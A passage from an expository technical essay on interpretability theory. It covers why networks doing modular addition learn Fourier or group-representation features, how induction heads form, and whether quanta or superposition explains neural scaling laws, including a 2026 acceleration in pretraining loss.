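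A single score also hides small features. When Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on photographs from ImageNet, three directions accounted for 80 per cent of the weight in CKA. A feature active on one text in 10,000 would probably not be active on any of 1,024 captions, so two models could differ in that feature without affecting the score.

A well-calibrated match can still help a researcher choose which layer of a new model to inspect first, as the layer-matching test did for networks with the same architecture. It also suggests that a simple map could translate one model's activations into the other's. Researchers can test this by stitching, or feeding the output of one network's early layers into another's later layers through a small trained connection. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi in which this worked for two vision networks, one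 trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places. Successful stitching shows that the later layers can use the translated activations, which a similarity score alone does not show. To claim a shared circuit, researchers would still have to find its parts in both models and intervene on them.

A match between two models' representations also doesn't establish what the activations mean. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) points out that measures based on correlation can't solve what philosophers call the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to horses and also to cows seen in poor light, correlation alone doesn't determine whether it stands for "horse" or for "horse or cow in poor light". Two models could share this state, and its meaning would still be ambiguous. The essay suggests looking at how a system uses the state in a task, which again means studying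 more than one layer. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) observes that people may not be able to interpret a pattern even if it recurs across models.

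## Can theory explain why a particular circuit forms?

Comparing two trained networks that are alike inside doesn't reveal what in their training made them alike. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* separates two questions about networks that do modular addition: which circuit a trained network implements (the reverse question), and why gradient descent on the training data produces that circuit (the forward question). Nanda and colleagues answered the reverse question when they found a network that adds by rotating around circles. This left open why training produces that circuit rather than a lookup table of every pair, which would also solve the task.

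### The comparison with evolution

Biologists often say that nothing in biology makes sense "except in the light of evolution". Simon and colleagues, echoing a 2022 essay by Saphra, suggest that a network's mechanisms may likewise make most sense in light of the training that produced them. On this view, a complete account of a mechanism explains both how it works and how it formed.

A network's training history matters most for explaining parts that have no current use. While Nanda's network was learning to add, it contained both the new circuit and the remains of its memorised solution. The record of training shows that those remains are left over from an earlier stage, whereas someone who examined only a single snapshot might look for a purpose in them.

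A circuit-level explanation can predict the effect of an ablation without any account of training, just as William Harvey could describe the circulation of the blood more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory of evolution. But it isn't enough to predict which changes to the data or architecture would have produced a different circuit, or whether another network should have the same one. Researchers can test answers to these questions more easily than biologists can test evolutionary explanations, because they can repeat a training run with one factor changed.

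### Learning the strongest frequency first

*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) describes training from very small weights as alternating between two steps. At first every neuron is dormant, meaning its weights are too small to affect the output much. A dormant neuron's weights change direction much faster than they grow. They turn towards the direction with the highest utility, which is the average product of the neuron's output and the network's remaining error. Eventually one neuron grows large enough to affect the output and becomes active. The active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling, which changes the remaining error and gives the dormant neurons a new direction to turn towards. The loss therefore stays flat for long periods, with sudden drops in between.

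Kunin and colleagues applied this to addition modulo 20. They built a list of values by adding three waves, with frequencies 1, 3 and 5 and strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and encoded each number by rotating the list that many places. Most experiments instead encode a number as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that number's position. Given two encoded numbers, the network had to output the encoding of their sum.

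In this theory, each wave the network has not yet learned adds *s*²/20 to the loss, where *s* is the wave's strength. The loss should therefore start at about 6.56 and fall to 1.56, then 0.31, then zero. The network should learn the strongest wave first because the highest utility a neuron can reach is proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so halving the strength cuts that maximum to an eighth. In the experiment, the network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its 18 neurons formed one group for each frequency. A simulation of the two-step theory from the same starting weights closely matched the training.

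The match is not a full proof, because Kunin and colleagues proved that their description converges to gradient flow only for a much simpler class of linear networks. For modular addition, they also assumed that all the neurons for one frequency become active together. The usual one-hot encoding, a single 1 with zeros elsewhere, contains every frequency at equal strength. In that case the theory doesn't predict the order in which the network learns the frequencies, so something other than the data must determine it.

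### How a neuron ends up with one frequency

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that random starting weights can break it. They trained a network with 512 neurons on all the pairs for addition modulo 23, using the usual encoding. At the start, each neuron's weights were a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies. By the end, each neuron had a single frequency, and its weights followed a cosine wave almost exactly.

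To see what training favours, suppose a neuron squares its total input, which is a wave in *a* plus a wave in *b*, both with phase *φ*. The square of

cos(*wa* + *φ*) + cos(*wb* + *φ*)

contains the term cos(*w*(*a* + *b*) + 2*φ*), which depends on the sum. The output weights can make best use of this term if they follow a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase.

Now let *u* be the strength of one frequency in the neuron's input weights and *v* its strength in the output weights. Let *δ* be the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. While all the weights are small, He and colleagues find that

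d*u*/d*t* ≈ 2*puv* cos *δ*

d*v*/d*t* ≈ *pu*² cos *δ*

Each frequency in each neuron evolves separately under these equations. A frequency grows fastest when *δ* is near zero, and training also shifts the phases so that *δ* shrinks.

Growth speeds up as the strengths increase, so small initial differences can be decisive. If two frequencies have aligned phases, with *u* equal to √2 times *v* for both, and one starts 10 per cent stronger, the weaker will have grown only tenfold by the time the stronger has grown a hundredfold. He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism, where a frequency's ticket is its starting strength and phase. They proved that if all the frequencies in a neuron start equally strong, the one with the smallest phase difference comes to dominate.

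The equations assume a squared activation function, while the trained network used one that replaces negative numbers with zero. To check whether this difference matters, the researchers swapped the activation function after training. With a square or an absolute value, the network still got every answer right. With *x* or *x*³, its accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, no better than guessing. The network therefore relies on the part of the activation function that the simplified theory keeps.

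### Why seeds give different frequencies

The random seed sets the starting strengths and phases, so this account identifies a definite cause of the variation between seeds. It also implies that the variation is easier to see in single neurons than in the whole network. If each of 512 neurons settles on one of 11 frequencies at random, the network will almost certainly use all 11. A given neuron's frequency may then change from one seed to another, while the overall mixture of frequencies stays much the same. With only 20 neurons, we would expect one or two frequencies to be missing, and which ones are missing would vary with the seed.

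In this simplified setting, researchers can predict a neuron's frequency from its starting weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* compares simplified equations with an actual training run, both started from the same weights, for a network with 50 neurons learning addition modulo 7. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 per cent of these. There are only three possible frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would have been right about a third of the time.

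The account doesn't yet explain the networks whose variation first attracted attention. Nanda's transformer had 512 MLP neurons and 56 possible frequencies. If each neuron had learned its frequency independently, the network would almost certainly have used all 56, but it used five. Its neurons shared one learned embedding, whereas the theory gives each neuron its own input weights. McCracken and colleagues had already found that networks without a learned embedding use every frequency, so a theory of seed variation in transformers would have to include the embedding.

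### Extending the result to all finite groups

A later paper, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), replaces frequencies with irreducible group representations. A group representation of dimension *d* contributes a *d*-by-*d* table of coefficients to a neuron's weights. The paper proves that, with probability one, each neuron keeps the coefficients of a single irreducible representation (and its complex conjugate) while the rest shrink to zero. The surviving table also has rank one, meaning it is one column multiplied by one row. For the four-dimensional standard representation of *S*₅, the 16 coefficients reduce to a column of four and a row of four.

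When the table has rank one, we get the neuron's weight for a group element by applying that element's matrix to one fixed vector and projecting the result onto another. The proof explains the origin of this form, which Wu and colleagues had already found by taking permutation networks apart. It doesn't derive everything they found, because the coset pattern also requires the fixed vector to be one of five evenly spaced ones, and having rank one doesn't guarantee that.

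The theorem also doesn't specify which group representation a neuron will keep. For groups in which the order of multiplication doesn't matter, He and colleagues proved that every representation except the trivial one is equally likely. Order does matter in *S*₅, so this result doesn't explain why the networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained on that group mostly learned the sign and standard representations.

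The training procedure is also artificial. It first adjusts the direction of each neuron's weights while holding their size fixed, then adjusts only the size. The convergence proof covers long-run training under a simplified loss, which is accurate when the network's outputs are small. The paper shows that real training stays close to the simplified version only for a limited time, which gets longer as the outputs are made smaller.

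### Deriving the waves from the data

In their analysis of modular addition, He and colleagues rewrite the weights as waves before following them through training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* objects that this method assumes the waves are relevant, and instead derives them from the training data.

Fix the first input *a*. Every second input *b* then goes with the answer *b* + *a*, so a table that pairs second inputs with answers is a shift by *a* places. These shift tables appear in the equations for the early gradient. To simplify the equations, we look for patterns *f* that a shift only multiplies by a constant:

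*f*(*b* + 1) = *ωf*(*b*)

After *p* steps the pattern is back where it started, so *ω*ᵖ must equal 1. The only such patterns are waves that complete a whole number of cycles in *p* steps, known as the Fourier frequencies. In terms of these waves, the equations separate, so each frequency evolves on its own.

The shift tables enter the equations through the second derivative of the activation function at zero. This derivative is zero for a linear function and for tanh, a common S-shaped function, so the theory predicts that networks using either will learn poorly. In experiments, a linear network could hardly learn even its training examples, and a tanh network did poorly on new ones. Squaring worked well, and so did ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, although the derivation doesn't strictly apply to ReLU because its slope jumps at zero.

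In this theory, weight decay eliminates any frequency that doesn't grow fast enough from its starting strength. The researchers tested this on addition modulo 113, with random labels on a tenth of the training examples. Without weight decay, the network memorised every training example and failed on new pairs. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.0005, it learned to add and did not memorise the random labels. At 0.001 it learned nothing. These runs used 80 per cent of the possible pairs, while the clean derivation needs all of them. The researchers estimate that the missing pairs add an error that averages zero. Their predicted gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as the real ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

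The same method gives a prediction for another task, bitwise XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 XOR 3 is 6, because 101 and 011 give 110. The patterns that simplify this task are lists of +1 and −1, known as the Hadamard basis, rather than smooth waves. A network trained on the numbers from 0 to 63 did develop weights of this kind. The prediction was not very risky, since XOR is a group operation and the Hadamard patterns are its irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues had already proposed an account for all finite groups that would have given the same prediction.

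All four derivations concern networks with two layers, but they differ in their other assumptions:

| Account | Activation function | Data | Training | What it derives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kunin and colleagues | Square | All pairs | Gradient flow from very small weights, with a squared-error loss | The order in which frequencies appear |
| He and colleagues, modular addition | Square in the theory | All pairs | The early stage of gradient flow from very small weights | The frequency that each neuron keeps |
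| He and colleagues, finite groups | Square | All pairs | Directions first, then sizes, with small outputs | One group representation per neuron, with rank one |
| *Probability-Signature Dynamics* | Smooth, with a non-zero second derivative at zero | All pairs, with a correction for missing ones | The early stage, with small weights and weight decay | The Fourier frequencies themselves |

### Neural collapse and the circle

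Circuit research can also show that a general law doesn't apply. Neural collapse, a regularity theorists found in image classifiers, predicts that a network with *P* possible answers will arrange them in *P* − 1 dimensions, which would be 96 for addition modulo 97. But when Tan, Gai and Zhang (*Beyond Neural Collapse*, 2026) trained two-layer networks on this task, both the number embeddings and the output weights ended up on a circle, which needs only two dimensions.

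They explain this as a trade-off in which spreading the answers over 96 dimensions separates them better but requires larger weights. In their worked example, the circle's loss is about 0.24 higher, but its weight penalty is 13.9 compared with 96.5. The circle therefore has the lower total once the weight-decay coefficient exceeds roughly 0.003.

This example assumes output scores so small that both arrangements would give the correct answer a probability of less than 3 per cent. If we make the scores ten times as large, the 96-dimensional arrangement has a loss of about 0.004 and the circle a loss of about 2.5, which raises the threshold to around 0.03. The trade-off still exists, but the published threshold doesn't apply to a network that answers confidently.

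Tan and colleagues also propose that the output weights become two-dimensional first and the embeddings follow. The gradient that reaches the embeddings is a combination of the output weights' directions. Once the output weights lie in a plane, the gradient can therefore move the embeddings only within a corresponding plane, and weight decay removes whatever lies outside it. Within the plane, evenly spaced points on a circle fit the addition labels best. This explains why the embeddings follow the output weights, but the derivation starts from the observation that the output weights have become two-dimensional.

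A single circle isn't the general rule either. Nanda's network used five frequencies, which take up ten dimensions. The wide networks that He and colleagues trained modulo 23 used all 11 frequencies, which take up 22 dimensions, or *p* − 1. If those frequencies are equally strong, the cosine between the output weights of any two answers is −1/22, exactly the spacing that neural collapse predicts. The results on modular addition therefore limit where the law applies, but they don't establish another law in its place. Tan and colleagues compare only one circle with all of them, so their argument doesn't show when a network will learn an intermediate number, such as five.

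### How attention heads form

Induction heads are a harder case for theory because the circuit spans two layers. Simon et al. cite Bietti et al. (2023), Reddy (2023) and Nichani et al. (2024) as examples of theory that the discovery of these heads inspired.

Kunin and colleagues analyse a simpler kind of in-context learning. Their model is a single attention layer without the usual nonlinear function. Each prompt contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule, and the model has to apply the rule to one more input. The rule changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't memorise it.

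The heads form one at a time. Each dormant head turns towards the direction in which the inputs vary most, among those that active heads don't already cover. The first head to grow large enough takes over that direction, and the loss drops. The remaining dormant heads then turn towards the next direction. The theory closely matched the training curves and recovered results that other researchers had derived separately for this model.

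This explains why a particular head comes to handle a particular part of the data, but it doesn't explain induction heads. Neither an induction head nor its previous-token head helps complete repeated text without the other, so a theory has to explain how training strengthens both. The network with two weights suggests how this might happen, since each weight speeds up the other's growth. But attention heads in a full transformer have many other uses during training, which the two-weight model leaves out.

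### The working assumptions of circuit research

Simon and colleagues list four assumptions on which circuit research relies, and they hope that theory can establish when each one holds. The derivations for modular addition already bear on all four:

| Assumption | Meaning | In networks that add |
|---|---|---|
| Linearity | Features correspond to directions | Each frequency needs two directions, one for its cosine and one for its sine |
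| Locality | A feature or circuit sits in a particular part of the network | Each neuron has one frequency, but each frequency uses many neurons |
| Sparsity | A feature or circuit matters on only a small fraction of inputs | Every frequency in use contributes to nearly every answer |
| Compositionality | Complex computations combine simpler ones | Training learns the frequencies separately, and their scores add up |

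The assumption of sparsity fails most clearly. A sparse autoencoder is designed to find features that are inactive on most inputs, but the theory of addition networks describes their features as waves, which are close to zero on only a few inputs. Sparsity can still be a reasonable assumption for language models, where a feature for DNA sequences is inactive in most texts. This suggests that sparsity depends on the task, and a good theory would predict from the data which tasks produce it.

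Whether features can be localized to single neurons depends on the activation function. Mixing the hidden neurons of a linear network need not change its output, so Kunin and colleagues had to analyze directions instead of individual neurons in that case. With a squared activation, mixing the neurons would change the output, and each neuron can acquire its own frequency. A researcher who looks for features in single neurons is implicitly assuming that mixing the layer's neurons would change the output.

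This case gives only weak support for compositionality, because the frequencies contribute separately to a total. That is easier to analyse than a circuit in which one layer builds on the results of another.

### How much of this applies to large models

None of these theories derives a circuit in a large language model. They rely on a short list of possible inputs, a rule that determines every answer and, in most cases, a complete table of examples. A language model has dozens of layers, and its training text doesn't cover every possible input or follow a single rule. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that theorists still lack a general class of solvable models that are both deep and nonlinear. Deep linear networks have realistic training dynamics but compute only linear functions. Kernel methods, the other main tool, can fit nonlinear functions but don't learn new features.

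The derivation of features from data has carried over best. Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the loop of months has the same form as the shift argument. Moving every month along by one doesn't change the table of how often months appear together, so waves are again the natural patterns. Theory correctly predicted how large models arrange the months, but not the circuit Llama uses to add them.

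Numbers in text may be another case. How often they are used varies with strong periods of 2, 5 and 10, so the tie between equally strong waves doesn't arise. If the two-layer theory is a guide, the data should determine which periods a model learns first, and the seed should matter less than in modular addition. Fu and colleagues found that many language models share these three periods, which fits this expectation. This support is only indirect, because they compared finished models, and the architecture and optimiser also matter.

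## Can facts about circuits explain laws about whole models?

Some theories of training predict which circuits will form, but researchers have also tried to reason from circuits up to the loss of a whole model, which often follows a simple scaling law. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured six Pythia models of different sizes and found that the average loss fell in proportion to *N*^−0.083, where *N* is the number of parameters outside the embedding. Ten times as many parameters therefore cut the loss by about 17 per cent, and halving it would take about 4,200 times as many. A 2020 study of other language models found a similar exponent, 0.076.

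If circuits do the predicting, their separate contributions must somehow add up to this power law.

### A bump in the loss curve

During training, a language model's loss normally falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Olsson and colleagues found one exception, a small bump early in training when the loss briefly falls faster. It appeared in every model they studied that had more than one layer, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For large models, that is 1 or 2 per cent of the way through.

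Induction heads, which complete repeated text, formed in the same window. So did most in-context learning: the models' advantage on the 500th token of a text over the 50th rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there, whatever the model's size. (A nat is a unit of loss based on natural logarithms. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability.)

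The change also showed up in single words. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models got better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", as an induction head would, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone doesn't establish a cause. The window didn't coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay, and small models trained on different data went through the same transition. But the models may have been acquiring a more general ability to combine attention heads across layers, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together. The timing evidence is also weaker for large models, because the researchers had only about 15 snapshots of each.

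They therefore changed the architecture. An attention head selects positions to attend to by matching against a vector at each one, called a key. The change let each head blend a token's key with the key of the token before it, in proportions learned during training. A single layer could then find the token that had followed the previous "cat", which normally takes two layers. One-layer models now developed in-context learning, which they otherwise barely develop, and deeper models developed it earlier.

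This is causal evidence that in-context learning appears once the architecture makes induction possible. Ablations in small models also support this, but less conclusively in models with MLP layers, where in-context learning could also come from interactions between MLP and attention layers. The researchers had no ablations for their largest models. Other mechanisms could take over later in training without changing the in-context learning score.

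### From one bump to the whole curve

Olah suggests that induction heads may be an especially visible example of a general pattern. Perhaps models contain many universal circuits that each lower the loss a little when they form, and larger models have a lower loss because they form more of them. Every valley in the loss landscape might then be produced by some circuit.

Most of these events would be too small to see in the average loss. A new circuit that lowered the loss by 5 nats on one token in 10,000 would lower the average by only 0.0005 nats. If thousands of such circuits form at different times, the loss curve will look smooth.

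Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that breakthroughs occur frequently throughout training and that averaging the loss hides them. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* looks at the loss on a million separate tokens in five training runs. The loss on a single token often changed suddenly, and the changes were surprisingly consistent from run to run, so many of them can't be noise. Some were increases, so a model does not simply accumulate abilities. A jump in one token's loss doesn't show which part of the network changed.

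Olah adds that a model might be unable to form a complex circuit until it has simpler ones to build on. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head. If researchers knew these dependencies, how much capacity each circuit takes up, and how much each circuit lowers the loss, they might be able to derive both training curves and scaling laws. Nobody has this information for a language model, but Michaud and colleagues derive a formula without it by making simpler assumptions.

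### Skills learned in order of use

Michaud and colleagues suppose that prediction depends on many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which a model either has or lacks. They call these quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete amounts. Models learn the most frequently used skills first. The frequencies follow a power law, so the *k*-th most common skill is needed for a fraction of examples

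*p*ₖ ∝ *k*^−(*a*+1)

where *a* is a positive number. In the simplest version, each example needs only one skill, and learning a skill lowers the loss by the same amount on every example that needs it.

The avoidable loss of a model with *n* skills is then proportional to the fraction of examples that need a skill it lacks. To find this fraction, we add up *p*ₖ for every *k* above *n*. The sum is close to the area under the curve *k*^−(*a*+1) beyond *n*, which is *n*^−*a*/*a*. Therefore

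avoidable loss ∝ *n*^−*a*

The loss follows a power law because the frequencies do, with an exponent that is smaller by one.

When *a* is 0.5, the most common skill is needed for 38 per cent of examples, the second for 13.5 per cent and the hundredth for 0.04 per cent. A model with the first 100 skills lacks the required one for 7.6 per cent of examples. With the first 400, that share falls to 3.8 per cent, so halving the avoidable loss takes four times as many skills.

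If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the model's size *N*, and the avoidable loss falls as *N*^−*a*. Data has a different exponent. Suppose a model learns a skill only if at least 100 training examples use it. Among *D* examples, about *Dp*ₖ use skill *k*, so the rarest skill the model learns is the one for which *Dp*ₙ = 100. This makes *n* proportional to *D*^(1/(*a*+1)), and so

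avoidable loss ∝ *D*^(−*a*/(*a*+1))

With *a* = 0.5, the exponent is −1/3:

| Training examples | Skills learned | Examples that need a missing skill |
|---|---|---|
| 261,000 | 100 | 7.6% |
| 2.09 million | 400 | 3.8% |
| 16.7 million | 1,600 | 1.9% |

Each row has eight times as much data as the one above, but only four times as many skills, because later skills are rarer and take more text to find. The same argument gives the same exponent for training time, if the number of steps needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to how often it is used.

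To check that real networks can behave like this, the researchers built a task out of 500 subtasks. Each input contained 100 bits and a label identifying the subtask. The network had to decide whether an odd number of 1s appeared among three particular bits, which were different for each subtask. The researchers made some subtasks more common than others, using *a* = 0.4.

The average loss roughly followed the predicted power laws, with exponents of −0.4 for parameters and about −0.29 for data. On any one subtask, however, networks succeeded only above a certain size or amount of data. The results for network size were noisier, possibly because the starting weights influence which subtasks a network learns. The experiment shows that many sudden gains can produce a smooth scaling law. But the researchers had built separate skills into the task, so the experiment gives no evidence that language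 is also made up of separate skills.

### Looking for quanta in language models

Michaud and colleagues next examined the loss on each of about 10 million tokens in the Pythia models. On some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a particular model size, as the theory predicts for a token that depends on one skill. On most, it fell over several sizes. Borrowing terms from genetics, they call the first kind of token monogenic and the second polygenic. A polygenic token would benefit from several skills that models learn at different sizes.

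This interpretation makes the theory hard to refute, since both sudden and gradual improvement now fit it. The researchers admit it could be simpler to treat learning as a smooth process. They also had only one model of each size, so a sudden drop might be noise. The consistent jumps in the five training runs reduce this worry, but those runs tracked learning over time rather than across model sizes.

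The theory also predicts how common each skill should be. If *N* has an exponent of 0.083, the frequency of the *k*th most common skill should be proportional to *k*^−1.083. This distribution has such a long tail that a model with a million skills would still have about 30 per cent of its initial avoidable loss. If the exponent were 0.5, it would have less than 0.1 per cent.

To test this, the researchers took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly. For each token, they calculated how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then grouped tokens with similar effects. They reasoned that two predictions made by the same part of the network should depend on the same weights. Many of the groups made sense. One consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence, even though the numbers differed.

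When the researchers ranked the groups by size, the sizes fell roughly as a power of the rank, with an exponent of −1.24 instead of the predicted −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the measured exponent is compatible with the prediction. But a range from −1.04 to −1.44 would fit any scaling exponent between 0.04 and 0.44, so this is a weak test. The grouping method also assumes that every token needs just one skill, although the researchers had concluded that most tokens probably need several.

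It is also doubtful that frequency alone determines the order of learning. *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training* reports that models learn frequent tokens earlier and forget them less often. They start with short, common word sequences and gradually refine their predictions of rarer ones. This fits the theory, but the paper also argues that some abilities have to come before others. If a common skill depends on a rare one, a model would have to learn the rare one first, and the simple link between frequency and loss would no longer hold. Michaud and colleagues mention such a hierarchy of skills as a possible improvement to their model.

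### Loss from overlapping directions

In the quanta theory, a model's loss comes from what it has not learned. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that much of the loss comes from features the model has learned but stores in overlapping directions. A language model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more concepts, in a space with at most a few thousand dimensions. Their representations interfere less as the number of dimensions grows.

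The size of the effect follows from geometry. Take two random directions in a space with *m* dimensions, each described by a vector of length 1. Their overlap is the dot product, which is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 if they are the same. We can rotate the space so that the first vector lies along an axis. The overlap is then just the second vector's coordinate on that axis. The squares of its *m* coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is special, so on average

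overlap² = 1/*m*

The typical overlap is about 0.1 with 100 dimensions and about 0.05 with 400. If the loss is squared error, doubling the width should halve the part of the loss that comes from interference.

When there are far more features than dimensions, choosing the directions carefully can't reduce their overlap much below the random average. For 50,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the largest squared overlap has a mathematical lower bound of 0.00098, while the average for random directions is 0.001.

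Liu and colleagues tested the idea on a small network that compresses a list of features into *m* numbers and then reconstructs it. Some features occur more often than others. They controlled how many features the network stored by adjusting weight decay.

With strong weight decay, the network kept the most common features and ignored the rest, which Liu and colleagues call weak superposition. The loss then depended on the sum of the ignored features' frequencies. The quanta theory has the same sum, with skills in place of features. It gives a power law in *m* only if the frequencies themselves follow a power law.

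Under strong superposition, the network represented every feature, using directions that overlapped. The loss fell roughly as 1/*m* whether the feature frequencies followed a power law, fell exponentially or fell linearly. It was also lower than in networks of the same width with weak superposition. The exponent stayed near 1 over a wide range of frequencies, but it rose when common features were far more frequent than rare ones.

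The researchers then analysed four families of open language models and found strong superposition in all of them. Loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to width. The Chinchilla scaling law, which DeepMind researchers had fitted to their own language models in 2022, also agreed with the prediction.

The agreement is impressive for a model with so few parts, but it doesn't show that width lowers the loss in language models. Wider language models usually also have more layers and more parameters, and any of these could lower the loss. The small network has no transformer layers, so it can't make the errors that a language model makes when it computes something wrongly. It was also trained on new data at every step, so the theory doesn't cover what happens when data is limited.

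### Why a matching exponent is weak evidence

The two theories seem to need different exponents. In a transformer, the number of parameters in a layer grows with the square of the width *m*. If the number of layers also grows in proportion to *m*, the total number of parameters *N* is proportional to *m*³, so a loss proportional to 1/*m* is proportional to *N*^(−1/3). The Pythia models had an exponent of 0.083, about a quarter of 1/3.

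But the figures may not be comparable. Both theories describe the avoidable loss, while the Pythia exponent describes the mean loss, which includes a part that no model can remove because text is never fully predictable. Suppose this unavoidable part is 2 nats, and a model with eight times as many parameters lowers the total loss from 4 nats to 3. The avoidable part falls from 2 nats to 1, which gives an exponent of 1/3, but a power law fitted to the totals would have an exponent of about 0.14.

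If the exponent for the avoidable loss were 1/3, the quanta theory would predict that the groups of tokens shrink as the rank to the power −1.33. The measured value of −1.24 is closer to this than to the original prediction of −1.08. The same measurement therefore fits two very different scaling exponents, and one of them, 1/3, is also the exponent that superposition predicts.

Other predictions separate the theories better, at least in their simplest forms:

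| | Quanta | Strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the avoidable loss | Skills the model lacks | Overlap between features it has |
| Rare skills or features become more common in the data | The exponent changes | The exponent stays near 1 over a wide range |
| A wider model with fewer layers and the same number of parameters | Same loss | Lower loss |
| Loss on one token as models grow | Drops suddenly when the model learns the skill | Falls gradually |

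Michaud and colleagues saw loss fall gradually on most tokens, which looks more like superposition, and suddenly on others, which looks more like quanta. Both could happen in one model. Liu and colleagues associate skills mainly with the transformer layers, and token representation with the embedding and the final step that turns activations into predictions. The loss of a real model would then have at least two sources, and which dominates could change with the model's size and shape.

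Universality matters more for the quanta theory than for the argument from superposition. The quanta theory assumes that models of different sizes learn the same skills in the same order. This is close to universality of function, though each model could use a different circuit for the same skill. The argument from superposition depends only on the number of features and the model's width, so two models could store entirely different features and still have the same loss.

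### When a trend breaks

Olah thinks researchers can develop a large-scale theory before they have a small-scale one. Biologists studied inheritance before they knew about DNA. But a small-scale theory can show where a large-scale law will fail. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, works well until the gas condenses into a liquid. To predict when that happens, physicists need to know how the molecules attract one another.

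Induction heads offer a modest example. Olah points out that one of the curves in the original study of scaling laws has a lump where one-layer networks give way to two-layer ones. Induction heads probably account for the lump, since a standard one-layer transformer can't form them. Researchers were explaining an irregularity they had already seen, which is easier than predicting one.

A much larger irregularity appeared in 2026. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the perplexity of the company's models at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses these figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5,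 all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

Standard scaling laws suggest a slowdown instead. If computing power grows by the same factor every year, the avoidable loss shrinks by a constant percentage, so each year's drop is smaller than the last. For example, an avoidable loss of 1 that shrinks by 10 per cent a year falls by 0.1 in the first year, 0.09 in the second and 0.081 in the third. For the loss to fall seven times as fast under an unchanged law, computing power that had been doubling every year would have to grow at least 128-fold a year.

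This doesn't necessarily mean that a scaling law has failed. A scaling law relates loss to size, data or computing power, whereas METR's graph tracks progress over time. More efficient training methods lower loss as extra computing power does, and they needn't arrive at a steady rate. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. On this account, a model called Spud, released around the time of the break, then combined two years of research, and OpenAI could quickly use computing power that had built up in the meantime. The commenter presents this as the leading explanation, not as an established fact.

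If that is right, the slow fall before 2026 was the anomaly, and the fast fall is partly a return to the earlier path. The training data may also have changed. The test contains only code, so a model trained on more or better code would score well on it even if its predictions of other text had improved much less.

None of the three small-scale accounts predicted the break, and one loss figure per model isn't enough to tell which could explain it. But each account suggests what to look for. If the quanta theory is right, loss is falling faster because models are acquiring skills faster, and the improvement should be concentrated in tokens that need the new skills. If the cause is less interference, the newer models should be wider or have features that overlap less, and the gains should be spread over many tokens. A new mechanism comparable to induction heads should leave a recognisable pattern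 in the text, as the mistake about Mrs Potter did.

Even a full explanation of the pretraining loss would cover only part of what makes current models capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the loss can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Reinforcement learning trains models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a circuit that forms or changes during that stage could greatly affect what a model can do without changing the pretraining loss.

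## Which level of explanation serves which purpose?

Researchers want explanations of neural networks for different purposes, such as finding out why a model misbehaved, forecasting how a larger model will perform, or making sure that a model will never do something dangerous. They also disagree about which level of explanation should generally come first, partly because they have different ideas about what an explanation is.

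### Laws and mechanisms

In 1948 the philosophers Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that we explain something by deducing it from premises that include a general law. A warmed balloon swells, for example, because all gases expand when heated at constant pressure. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) contrasts this law with the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 were bald. That may be true, but only by coincidence, so it can't explain why any particular member was bald. The conservation law for the two-weight network fits Hempel and Oppenheim's pattern, because we can deduce the final weights from the law and the starting weights.

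A mechanistic explanation describes parts, what each part does, and how they work together to produce the result. The account of induction heads is an example, because it follows information from one attention head to the next. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic interpretability seeks explanations in this sense. They consider it a key advantage that such explanations show where someone could intervene to change the result.

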